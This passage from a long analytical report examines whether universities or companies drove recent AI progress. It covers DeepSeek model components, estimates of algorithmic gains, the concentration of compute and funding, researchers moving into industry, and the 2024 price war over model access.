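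DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can ruin the precision of every number scaled with it. DeepSeek limited this problem by scaling the numbers in small groups. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

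### What the developers were trying to do

Multi-head latent attention has the clearest commercial purpose in the table. While a model writes an answer, it stores keys and values for all the earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Latent attention stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer, from which the model can recover what it needs. A company whose model answers millions of questions pays for this memory each time. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives efficient inference, meaning cheaper use of the trained model, as the reason for the design.

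Nine of the thirteen parts were designed at least partly to save computation or memory. That alone is poor evidence of commercial pressure, because a university group with four GPUs has as much reason to save them as a company does. RMSNorm, one of the nine, simplifies layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size by subtracting their average and then dividing by their spread. Zhang and Sennrich showed that a network could skip the subtraction and run faster with similar results.

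Theory led to rotary position encoding, which came from a Shenzhen company that makes customer-service software. Su and colleagues wanted the attention score between two words to depend on how far apart they are, not on where they sit in the text. They wrote this as an equation:

⟨f(q, m), f(k, n)⟩ = g(q, k, m − n)

Here q is a query at position m, k is a key at position n, and the left-hand side is the attention score between them. One solution is to group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the word's position. Position then affects the score only through the difference between the query's and key's angles. If each position adds 10 degrees, that difference is 50 degrees for words at positions 2 and 7, and also for words at positions 102 and 107.

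Shazeer developed the activation function SwiGLU at Google through trial and error. An activation function is the rule that each unit applies to its input, such as AlexNet's max(0, *x*). Shazeer tested several variants that multiply two signals together and found that they lowered the loss, but his only explanation was "divine benevolence".

### University methods for training and running models

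Some university methods that aren't in the table are also widely used in industry. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo introduced in 2022, speeds up attention without changing its result. A chip has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its processors. Ordinary attention writes a score for every pair of tokens to the main memory, or 64 million scores per head for an 8,000-token text. FlashAttention processes the text in blocks that fit in the fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never writes out the full set of scores. Dao's team also analysed how much data any exact method must move between the two memories. Researchers at Google had published a memory-saving version of attention a few months earlier, so a fast version would probably have appeared soon anyway.

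Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford simplified training on human preferences in 2023. The InstructGPT procedure needed a separate reward model and then reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses a mathematical result about the solution to that problem. The best language model for any given reward model already contains the scores, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt:

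score of an answer = β × log(its new probability / its original probability)

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Putting these scores into the formula that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer gives a training loss for the language model itself, so a developer can train it directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used this method for Llama 3 in 2024, which makes it one of the best examples of university theory entering large commercial models. However, it replaced a process that already worked, so it saved effort more than it added a new ability.

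vLLM, from a team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, lets one machine serve more users. Earlier systems set aside a long stretch of memory for each answer in case it turned out to be long, and only 20 to 38% of that memory held anything useful. Kwon and colleagues borrowed a technique from operating systems, which divide memory into small pages and hand them out as programs need them. In their 2023 paper, this allowed two to four times as many answers at the same speed. The motive resembles a company's, because the aim was to lower the cost of serving customers, but the developers had no customers of their own to keep.

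### What DeepSeek-V4 changed

DeepSeek's next major design kept much of its predecessor. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Transformer with DeepSeekMoE, rotary encoding, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and the same multi-token prediction. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek estimates that it trails the leading closed models on reasoning by three to six months.

The biggest loss for universities is the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. DeepSeek-V4 trains most of its weights with Muon and keeps AdamW for only a few parts, such as the first and last layers. AdamW sets the size of each weight's change separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

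Keller Jordan developed Muon in 2024 with collaborators including MIT researchers. They worked partly through a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which was neither a normal university project nor a response to customers. The company Moonshot AI adapted Muon to much larger models in 2025, and OpenAI hired Jordan. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek has since improved the method by applying it to each attention head separately, which also worked in two other companies' models, GLM 5 and Kimi-K3.

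The new connections between layers are an example of a company using theory. In most deep networks, each layer adds its output to a running signal. Researchers at ByteDance proposed carrying several parallel signals and mixing them between layers, but when DeepSeek stacked many such layers, training often became unstable. If each of 61 layers amplified the signal by only 10%, it would end up more than 300 times as strong. DeepSeek therefore allows only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Such a matrix cannot amplify the signal, even when many are applied in sequence. The program approximates this form by rescaling the columns and then the rows, and repeats the cycle 20 times.

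Elsewhere in the same model, DeepSeek relied on two fixes it couldn't explain. Training sometimes went wrong when extreme values appeared in the expert layers. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights helped, and so did capping some of the values at 10. DeepSeek writes that the theory behind both fixes "remains an open question".

DeepSeek designed the model's attention system itself, to handle long documents and long chains of reasoning. The system merges neighbouring tokens before applying attention, in groups of four in some layers and 128 in others. With a million tokens, the larger version of the model needs 27% as much computation per new token as DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much memory to store earlier tokens.

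DeepSeek-V4 contains more company-designed parts than its predecessor and depends less on AdamW, though it still uses methods from Edinburgh and other universities. DeepSeek is only one Chinese developer, and its designs may differ from those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outsiders cannot trace the origins of the methods in those companies' leading models in the same way.

### How to measure what a method added

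A count of methods gives RMSNorm and the Transformer equal weight, although they are far from equally important. Compute-equivalent gain measures the difference. If an old method needs *C* operations to reach a certain performance and a new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*), the new method's gain is *f*(*C*). A gain of 4 at 10²¹ operations means the new method reaches the same performance with 2.5 × 10²⁰. Some methods have the same gain at every scale, while the gain of others increases with *C*.

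Ho and colleagues (2024) used the reported results of hundreds of language models to estimate the total effect of algorithmic progress. They concluded that it cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving the requirement roughly every eight months. Their estimate does not show which methods were responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimated how much each method added in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss. For methods that are hard to test at this size, they used other studies or calculations. The table shows their results and where each method came from.

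| Method | Compared with | Gain | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | LSTM, an older recurrent network | 352 (extrapolated to 2023) | Google |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | Kaplan's balance | 3.7 (calculated for 2023) | DeepMind |
| Mixture of experts | Using all weights for every token | Up to 2 (other studies) | Google, after MIT and Toronto |
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | The original order | 1.87 | Facebook |
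| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 | Freiburg, based on Adam from Amsterdam and Toronto |
| Rotary position encoding | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 | Zhuiyi Technology |
| SwiGLU | GELU, an activation function from Berkeley and Chicago | 1.17 | Google |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 | Edinburgh and Zurich |

The team found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW, so nearly all of AdamW's gain comes from Adam. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%.

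Multiplying the separate gains together overstates the total. At this small scale, the modern Transformer had a combined gain of 7.9 over an LSTM, whereas multiplication predicted 21.7. For four of the changes made since 2017, multiplication predicted 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components depend on one another. An old component might work worse in a modern model than in the model it came from, so swapping components one at a time would exaggerate what each contributes.

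### The gains that grow with compute

The small experiments fell far short of 22,000. Even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers, the total came to about 76. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some methods become more valuable at larger scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × *C*^(−α)

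The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α, which sets how fast the rest falls, was 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the factor by which switching to a Transformer reduces the compute needed. The measured factor was 7.9 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one. Extending the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the amount of compute typical in 2017 and 352 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the team takes as typical of notable models in 2023.

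Balancing model size and data correctly also matters more at larger scales. By the team's formula, following Kaplan's advice wastes about 1% of the compute at 10¹⁹ operations and less than a fifth at 10²⁰. It requires 3.7 times as much compute as Chinchilla's balance at 1.3 × 10²² operations, and about 11 times as much at GPT-3's budget of 3.1 × 10²³.

The Transformer's 352-fold gain, multiplied by 3.7 for Chinchilla and 2.6 for everything else, gives a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. On that basis, the Transformer accounts for 72% and Chinchilla for about 16%. The remaining 12% covers mixture of experts and a decade of better optimisers, normalisation, activation functions and position encodings. Most of the university-only parts of DeepSeek-V3 belong to this group.

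This is strong evidence for company research, but the 352 includes more than Google's contribution. The LSTM in the comparison has no attention mechanism, so the figure combines the gain from attention, which came from Montreal, with the gain from removing the recurrent network. Because the LSTM is the baseline, the figure also excludes the contribution of the LSTM itself, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber developed at universities and a Swiss research institute in the 1990s. DeepMind's 3.7 depends on its baseline too, since it comes from correcting advice that OpenAI had published two years earlier. If the field had never followed that advice, it would not have needed the correction.

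Recurrent networks would also have improved if nobody had invented the Transformer. In 2023, Gu at Carnegie Mellon and Dao at Princeton introduced Mamba, a kind of recurrent network that matched Transformers of similar size in tests with up to about three billion weights. Without the Transformer, more researchers would have worked on such alternatives, and the loss would have been smaller than a factor of 352.

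### Why large gains favour the owners of computers

When a method's gain grows with scale, the method helps developers with larger budgets more. If the trend continued to 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of a run on fifty thousand chips, a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would be about 18 times larger than at 1.3 × 10²², but nobody has tested this. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress for small developers has been closer to the rate of hardware progress, with a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations.

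That contrast exaggerates the disadvantage of universities. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes 10¹⁶ in ten seconds, far less than almost any academic project uses. Four such chips would reach the 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10²² in about 38 days. An academic group in 2026 can therefore get most of the Transformer's measured benefit, which was out of reach in 2017, when chips were roughly a hundred times slower.

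Scale matters more for discovering such methods. At 10¹⁹ operations, Kaplan's and Chinchilla's recipes perform almost equally well, so a laboratory limited to that budget would have little reason to prefer either. A method could even do worse in small tests but better at large scale, and then only a large developer would find out. The Transformer's advantage was easier to spot, because a nearly eightfold gain is obvious even in a tiny model. Universities could still investigate such methods after a company had identified them. In 2024, Porian and colleagues, led from Tel Aviv University, reproduced Kaplan's result with fairly small models and traced its error to details such as how Kaplan's team had counted computation and begun each training run.

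Growing budgets can also make an old idea look like continuing algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute every year. Nobody invents anything, yet the developer's algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, and not at all when compared with earlier Transformers of the same design. Companies that bought more chips may therefore deserve the credit for some of what looks like algorithmic progress, regardless of who had the original idea.

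### How far to trust these figures

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, about a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2. Training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the total. Making the gap between the exponents 25% narrower or wider changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Redrawing the curves another way widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million, so the experiments can't rule out a total of 22,000. The claim that the Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain is safer, because it held in all these variations.

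The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and very little time tuning LSTMs. The experiments used a single LSTM layer because one worked better than two at these sizes, but larger networks might benefit from more. Better settings for the LSTM would reduce the Transformer's share. For Chinchilla, the 3.7 figure compares two recipes, and the gain in real models may have been different because nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's balance before 2022.

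A measure based on operation counts also misses some of the university methods described above. FlashAttention and vLLM save time and memory without reducing the number of operations needed for training, so their compute-equivalent gain is about 1. RMSNorm also mainly saves time. Direct preference optimisation adds nothing by this measure because it is applied only after pre-training.

### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

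Later work suggests the original total was too high. Whitfill (2025) pointed out that models with better algorithms usually also had more compute, which makes their effects hard to separate in historical data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten, to around 2,200, which is close to their own estimate of 3,360. Estimates for the Transformer agree more closely than the totals. Ho and colleagues put its gain at about 60, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) put it at 20 to 50 for models trained with around 10¹⁹ operations.

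The contribution of training data is harder to measure. The MIT team left it out of its total because losses measured on different datasets aren't comparable. Most historical web datasets differ in efficiency by less than a factor of three, but the developers of DCLM, a dataset that universities and companies built together in 2024, claim a tenfold gain. In September 2026, Patel and Han argued that most of the recent progress in pre-training comes from data. If they are right, the list of architectural methods omits the most important recent contribution. Companies publish even less about their data than about their designs.

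None of the totals covers training done after pre-training, which now produces much of the improvement. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the post-training techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that they gain the equivalent of about a tenfold increase in training compute, although they cost considerably more to run. If that estimate is right, this one change was worth more than Chinchilla's correction, and more than all the smaller pre-training improvements of the previous decade combined.

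## Who has the computers, the money and the researchers?

Companies own most of the world's large AI computers, spend far more on AI than governments do, and employ about two-thirds of AI researchers in the United States. These resources help explain why companies build the leading models, because the methods that contributed most to AI progress over the past decade work best with a lot of compute. But they don't show who drove that progress. Companies may have taken the lead because they were rich, or they may have spent so much because university researchers had produced ideas and people worth paying for.

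### Who owns the large computers

The compute used to train the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, trace this to two changes. Each year, companies' fastest supercomputers became about 3 times as fast, and the largest training runs became about 1.4 times as long.

The dataset covers about 500 machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025, each at least 1% as fast as the fastest one at the time. Companies owned less than 40% of their total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Governments' and universities' share fell from about 60% to 15%, and the rest had mixed owners. The dataset includes only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true company share is probably higher.

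The table shows the fastest machine in the dataset at four dates, measured in 16-bit operations.

| Date | Machine and owner | AI chips | Peak operations per second | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 28,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | $200 million |
| June 2023 | Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 38,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a, Meta | 25,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | $900 million |
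| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | $7 billion |

Public institutions owned the fastest known machine every June from 2019 to 2023, including the June after ChatGPT's launch. The dataset may omit faster company machines, since Google publishes little about its own. Even so, governments had very large computers while companies were taking the lead in AI.

Public machines have since fallen behind. The fastest ones improved 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for company machines, so the gap widened by about 40% a year. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is 22% as fast as Colossus. It would have been the fastest machine in the dataset in June 2024, but the laboratory uses it mainly for nuclear weapons research, so it does not necessarily help universities.

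Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses outside the frontier laboratories.

### What a university researcher can use

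The gap in computing resources between large companies and universities is often called the compute divide. Besiroglu and colleagues measured it in papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, where teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Around 30% of the company teams had better hardware than any academic team. The paper gives its sample size as 2,333 papers in one place and 519 in another. The comparison leaves out training runs that companies never wrote up for a conference, so it probably understates the gap at the top.

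The figure of four GPUs for a typical academic comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for one project. Most could have their GPUs for days at a time, and some for weeks. About 85% had no budget for renting computers over the internet. A machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to rent for five years. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, so respondents may not be typical.

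Four A100s for a week make a reasonable example of a university allocation. Each chip can perform 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at best. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve about 40% of peak speed, which gives

4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

The next table shows how long the same four chips would take to match some well-known training runs. The AlexNet figure assumes that its two graphics cards also ran at 40% of their peak speed.

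| Training run | Operations | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 20 years |
| Fifty thousand fast chips for 100 days | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 27,000 years |

The last figure is longer than the 3,400 years given earlier because A100s are older and slower than the chips in that example. In practice, four A100s could not train GPT-3, because they have 320 gigabytes of memory between them and GPT-3's weights alone take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

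Academics have far more compute than the AlexNet team did, but a much smaller fraction of what the leading models need. In 2012, a student with two graphics cards could set a record on the field's main benchmark. Doing the equivalent today would require a machine that costs billions of dollars.

Better software partly makes up for academia's shortage of computing power. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days, using about a third as many GPU-days. They timed a few training steps and extrapolated rather than completing the run. The same method gives an estimate of 170 days for a version with 6.9 billion weights, which is longer than almost any academic can keep the chips.

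### Company spending and public funding

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. US federal funding for AI research and development is around $3.3 billion a year, so the four companies' planned spending is roughly 220 times as large.

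That ratio compares capital spending, which pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, with federal research money, which pays largely for people and projects. Much of the companies' capacity runs search engines, advertising, other companies' software and models that have already been trained. The $3.3 billion also excludes money from universities themselves, charities, US states and other countries, while the four companies build all over the world. The ratio is good evidence that universities cannot buy comparable machines, but it is a poor measure of how much each side spends on finding new ideas.

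A comparison of research budgets shows a much smaller gap. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compares $1.5 billion in federal non-defence funding for academic AI research with a similar amount that Google spent on DeepMind alone. DeepMind could also concentrate its money on a few projects, while a government usually spreads grants across hundreds of universities.

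Public money still supports a lot of research on large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* finds that, of the papers that named a type of funder, about 85% had government funding and 29% had company funding, with some having both. But only about 15% of all the papers named a type of funder, and company employees rarely list their own employer as one.

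### Recent changes to science budgets

American research grants have become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants. The share of applications that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%. These figures cover all the sciences the NSF supports, not just AI.

According to the article, this suggests that money is moving towards fewer, larger projects. Paying several years of a grant upfront would produce the same pattern, because each new award would use more of that year's budget.

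Median research spending at 57 American computing departments that award doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the last of those years, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending near the bottom barely changed. The best-funded departments probably have the strongest chance of contributing to frontier AI, so the average academic's situation may be a poor guide to what universities can do.

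The newer programmes also favour departments with large teams and administrative staff. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science and set the first deadline about six weeks later.

### Public computing programmes

The main American attempt to narrow the compute divide is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers access to computers, data and models. Companies provide some of these. The NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is making it permanent.

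On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes an award of $35 million over five years. The award pays for organisation and services, including training, user support and a single website for requesting resources, while other programmes and partners provide the computers. The centre may make existing machines easier to use, but $7 million a year won't do much to close a gap of billions of dollars.

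The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. More users would not necessarily bring universities closer to the frontier, because dividing a fixed amount of compute among more people leaves each with less. The benefits may also go mostly to universities that already have the most resources. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities had about 71% of the users of the NSF's shared computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

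Switzerland has taken a more concentrated approach. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to provide 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the country's universities. In September 2025, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 20 times GPT-3's total and one-seventieth of the fifty-thousand-chip run. Universities can train large models if a government lets them use a national machine for one project, though they will still be some way behind the leading companies.

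The Chinese government has also paid for large models built outside companies. Besiroglu and colleagues note that state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence provide unusually generous funding and compute, and suggest that the divide between industry and academia may be narrower there.

### Where AI researchers work

The best data on American AI researchers come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). They linked researchers named on scientific papers to confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau. For each name, they looked for people who lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, then kept the person whose pay records showed a job there within two years of publication. This worked for 63% of author-paper pairs and produced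 a sample of 42,000 researchers whose most common field was AI or a closely related subject.

In pay records, 68% of the AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Pay records are better than publications for counting researchers in industry because many publish much less after joining a company, so a count based on papers misses them.

Industry in this study means every employer other than colleges, universities and some training schools, so it includes hospitals and non-profit institutes. A researcher is anyone who has written at least one paper, even if they now do ordinary engineering. The 68% therefore overstates the share doing company research on AI. Nearly half of these researchers already worked outside universities a decade before AlexNet.

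Pay for the highest-earning researchers has diverged sharply between groups. The table shows the annual earnings a researcher needs to be in the top 1% of each group, in 2015 dollars.

| Sector | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The pay gap between industry and academia grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. The industry figure includes shares employees had received and options they had cashed in, but not options they still held, so the real gap may be larger. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues think this was mainly because doctoral students and part-time teachers made up a growing proportion of the data, so professors probably didn't take large pay cuts.

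As company pay rose, the share of academics who moved to industry each year grew from 2.2% in the early 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry for the next five years. Among those who remained in universities, 11.5% held a second job from 2017 to 2021, up from 9.9% before. These records don't include consulting fees, so the true share doing outside work is higher.

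Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moves to large, established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect the increase to the Transformer, which suited companies with large amounts of data and compute. However, they define an established firm as one at least 20 years old, and Google reached that age in 2018, so part of the increase may come from Google changing category. OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count as established, and the data end in 2021, before most of the competition over chatbots.

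Universities also lose people before they become professors. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's index, 70.7% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2022 and 20% stayed in academia. In 2011, the two shares were about equal. Most of the 2022 cohort chose their jobs before the technology industry's large layoffs, so later graduates may have chosen differently.

### What changes when researchers move

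Akcigit and colleagues measured the effect of joining industry by comparing academics who took industry jobs with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. This is better than a comparison with people who stayed put, because everyone in both groups was willing to change jobs. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year and receiving 530% more patents than the other group. Their pay was 63% higher.

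A 530% increase means about 6.3 times as many patents, from a low starting point. The chance of receiving any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points, so a small group probably accounts for most of the increase. The 65% decline in papers doesn't show whether people did less research. They may have done the same amount and kept it inside the company, or moved to engineering work that would never have produced a paper.

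Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points. Because the two groups were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that companies recruit people for their published research.

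Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves leave the public with about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year, less than half a percent of the roughly 258,000 published in 2024. The loss is probably more serious than the percentage suggests, because companies choose people whose work has already passed a difficult selection. But if those people improve frontier models faster at a company than they would have at a university, AI progress may speed up even as the public learns less about it.

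### Can research matter without a frontier-scale cluster?

Many researchers argue that good ideas don't need the largest computers. The strongest evidence comes from *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, which found that accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs, with no significant difference between academic and company teams. A typical project had about five people and lasted about four months.

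The mean was 46 GPUs, so a few projects used far more than the rest. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. When the team asked authors, 46% said they had used more than their paper reported and 15% said they had used fewer. GPU counts also don't account for differences in chip speed. Companies dominated the high end of total computing speed, and institutions with more compute tended to produce more highly cited work.

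A larger problem is that only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, which used significantly more GPUs. Nearly half studied how to use finished models, and another 36% studied post-training. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models. Four GPUs may be enough because a company has already paid for the pre-training.

Small-scale research can still matter. FlashAttention and direct preference optimisation both came from small university teams, and companies adopted them for very large models. The shift towards post-training should make small-scale work more useful, but developers also spend heavily on post-training, so this advantage may not last.

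A lack of compute prevents some important experiments. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the language-processing researchers surveyed had fewer than eight GPUs, and 57% had been unable to run experiments for lack of resources. Fifteen people had access to about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. Researchers at small companies had some of the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, which suggests that the need for compute depends heavily on the research question.

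OpenAI's CLIP model learned to match images with captions, and researchers at first credited its success mainly to its training objective. Controlled experiments from Google about two years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues, who give this example, argue that universities are the ideal place for such tests but often skip them because pre-training costs too much.

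### Did the resources or the ideas come first?

Universities withdrew most from the kind of research that led to frontier models, which supports the case that resources made industry the driver. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 25 areas of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. Where abstracts used 10% more words connected with large-scale computing, the share of papers by university-only teams was 1.7% lower, and 2.8% lower in language modelling. This is only a correlation, and commercial interest in a topic could have attracted both companies and large computers. But the finding fits what academics say about experiments they cannot afford.

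Pilz and colleagues also describe a cycle in which investors saw from GPT-3 and GitHub Copilot what large models could do, and their money paid for larger machines and better models, which attracted more investment. A university with an equally good idea could not enter that cycle because it had no product for investors to back.

The opposing case is that companies paid for ideas and people that universities had already produced. The order of events supports this for the early years. AlexNet ran on $1,000 of hardware, and companies bid for its creators afterwards. Top pay rose steeply in the 2010s, once deep learning had begun to work. Conference acceptances also support this case, since companies recruited researchers after they had published their ideas.

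Lack of hardware was probably not the main reason the public sector and universities didn't build GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Summit, a public supercomputer, could have performed all of GPT-3's training operations in a little over five days at only a fifth of its peak speed, and universities had people who understood the methods.

Summit's operators shared its time among many sciences, and no university group had a large engineering team ready to commit a national machine to one language model. OpenAI could concentrate people and compute on a single risky project. This supports the case for industry, but the advantage came as much from organisation and willingness to take the risk as from wealth. OpenAI's advantage also weakens the claim that ideas alone were enough, because the Transformer had been public for three years.

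Hardware has since become a much tighter limit. The cost of the fastest known machine rose from $900 million in June 2024 to $7 billion in March 2025, and no university or government had anything similar. If public machines kept improving 1.9-fold a year, they would match Colossus's March 2025 performance a little over two years later. Without companies, the delay would probably be longer, because company orders pay for much of the development of faster chips.

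## What has competition on price and usefulness changed since ChatGPT?

Since ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022, AI companies have had many paying customers who can leave for a rival. Competition for those customers has lowered prices and moved a lot of research towards programming. Its effect on how fast frontier models improve is much less certain, because progress sped up around the time companies began training reasoning models.

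### How a price cut could lead to a better model

The argument about prices is that when one company charges less, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. A company that halves the cost of answering a question can match the lower price and still make money, so the rivals put researchers to work on efficiency. That work frees some of their chips, which they use to train a larger model or to let the existing one reason for longer.

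Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses half to answer customers and half for research. If a new method doubles the number of answers each chip can produce, the company can serve the same customers with 25,000 chips and use 75,000 for research, 50% more than before. But if lower prices lead customers to ask twice as many questions, the company still needs 50,000 chips to answer them, and research gets no additional chips.

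The second outcome seems closer to what happened. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the cost of computing has been falling sharply, but usage has grown even faster and the industry is not buying enough chips to meet demand. Extra customers bring in money for more chips, so the argument can still hold, but it then depends on revenue as much as on efficiency. Cheaper tokens can also improve answers directly, because a model can write a longer chain of reasoning for the same money.

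### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek started the best-known price war in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, V2's score is within the margin of error of the original GPT-4's. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article on that summer's price cuts, lists V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $0.28 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). GPT-4 cost $30 and $60 for the same amounts.

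| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | DeepSeek | Offers V2 at 1 yuan per million input tokens |
| 15 May 2024 | ByteDance | Offers its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May 2024 | Alibaba | Cuts Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 May 2024 | Baidu | Makes two smaller models free |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Halves the input price of GPT-4o |
| August 2024 | Google | Cuts the input price of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 78% |
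| June 2025 | OpenAI | Cuts the price of o3 by 80% |

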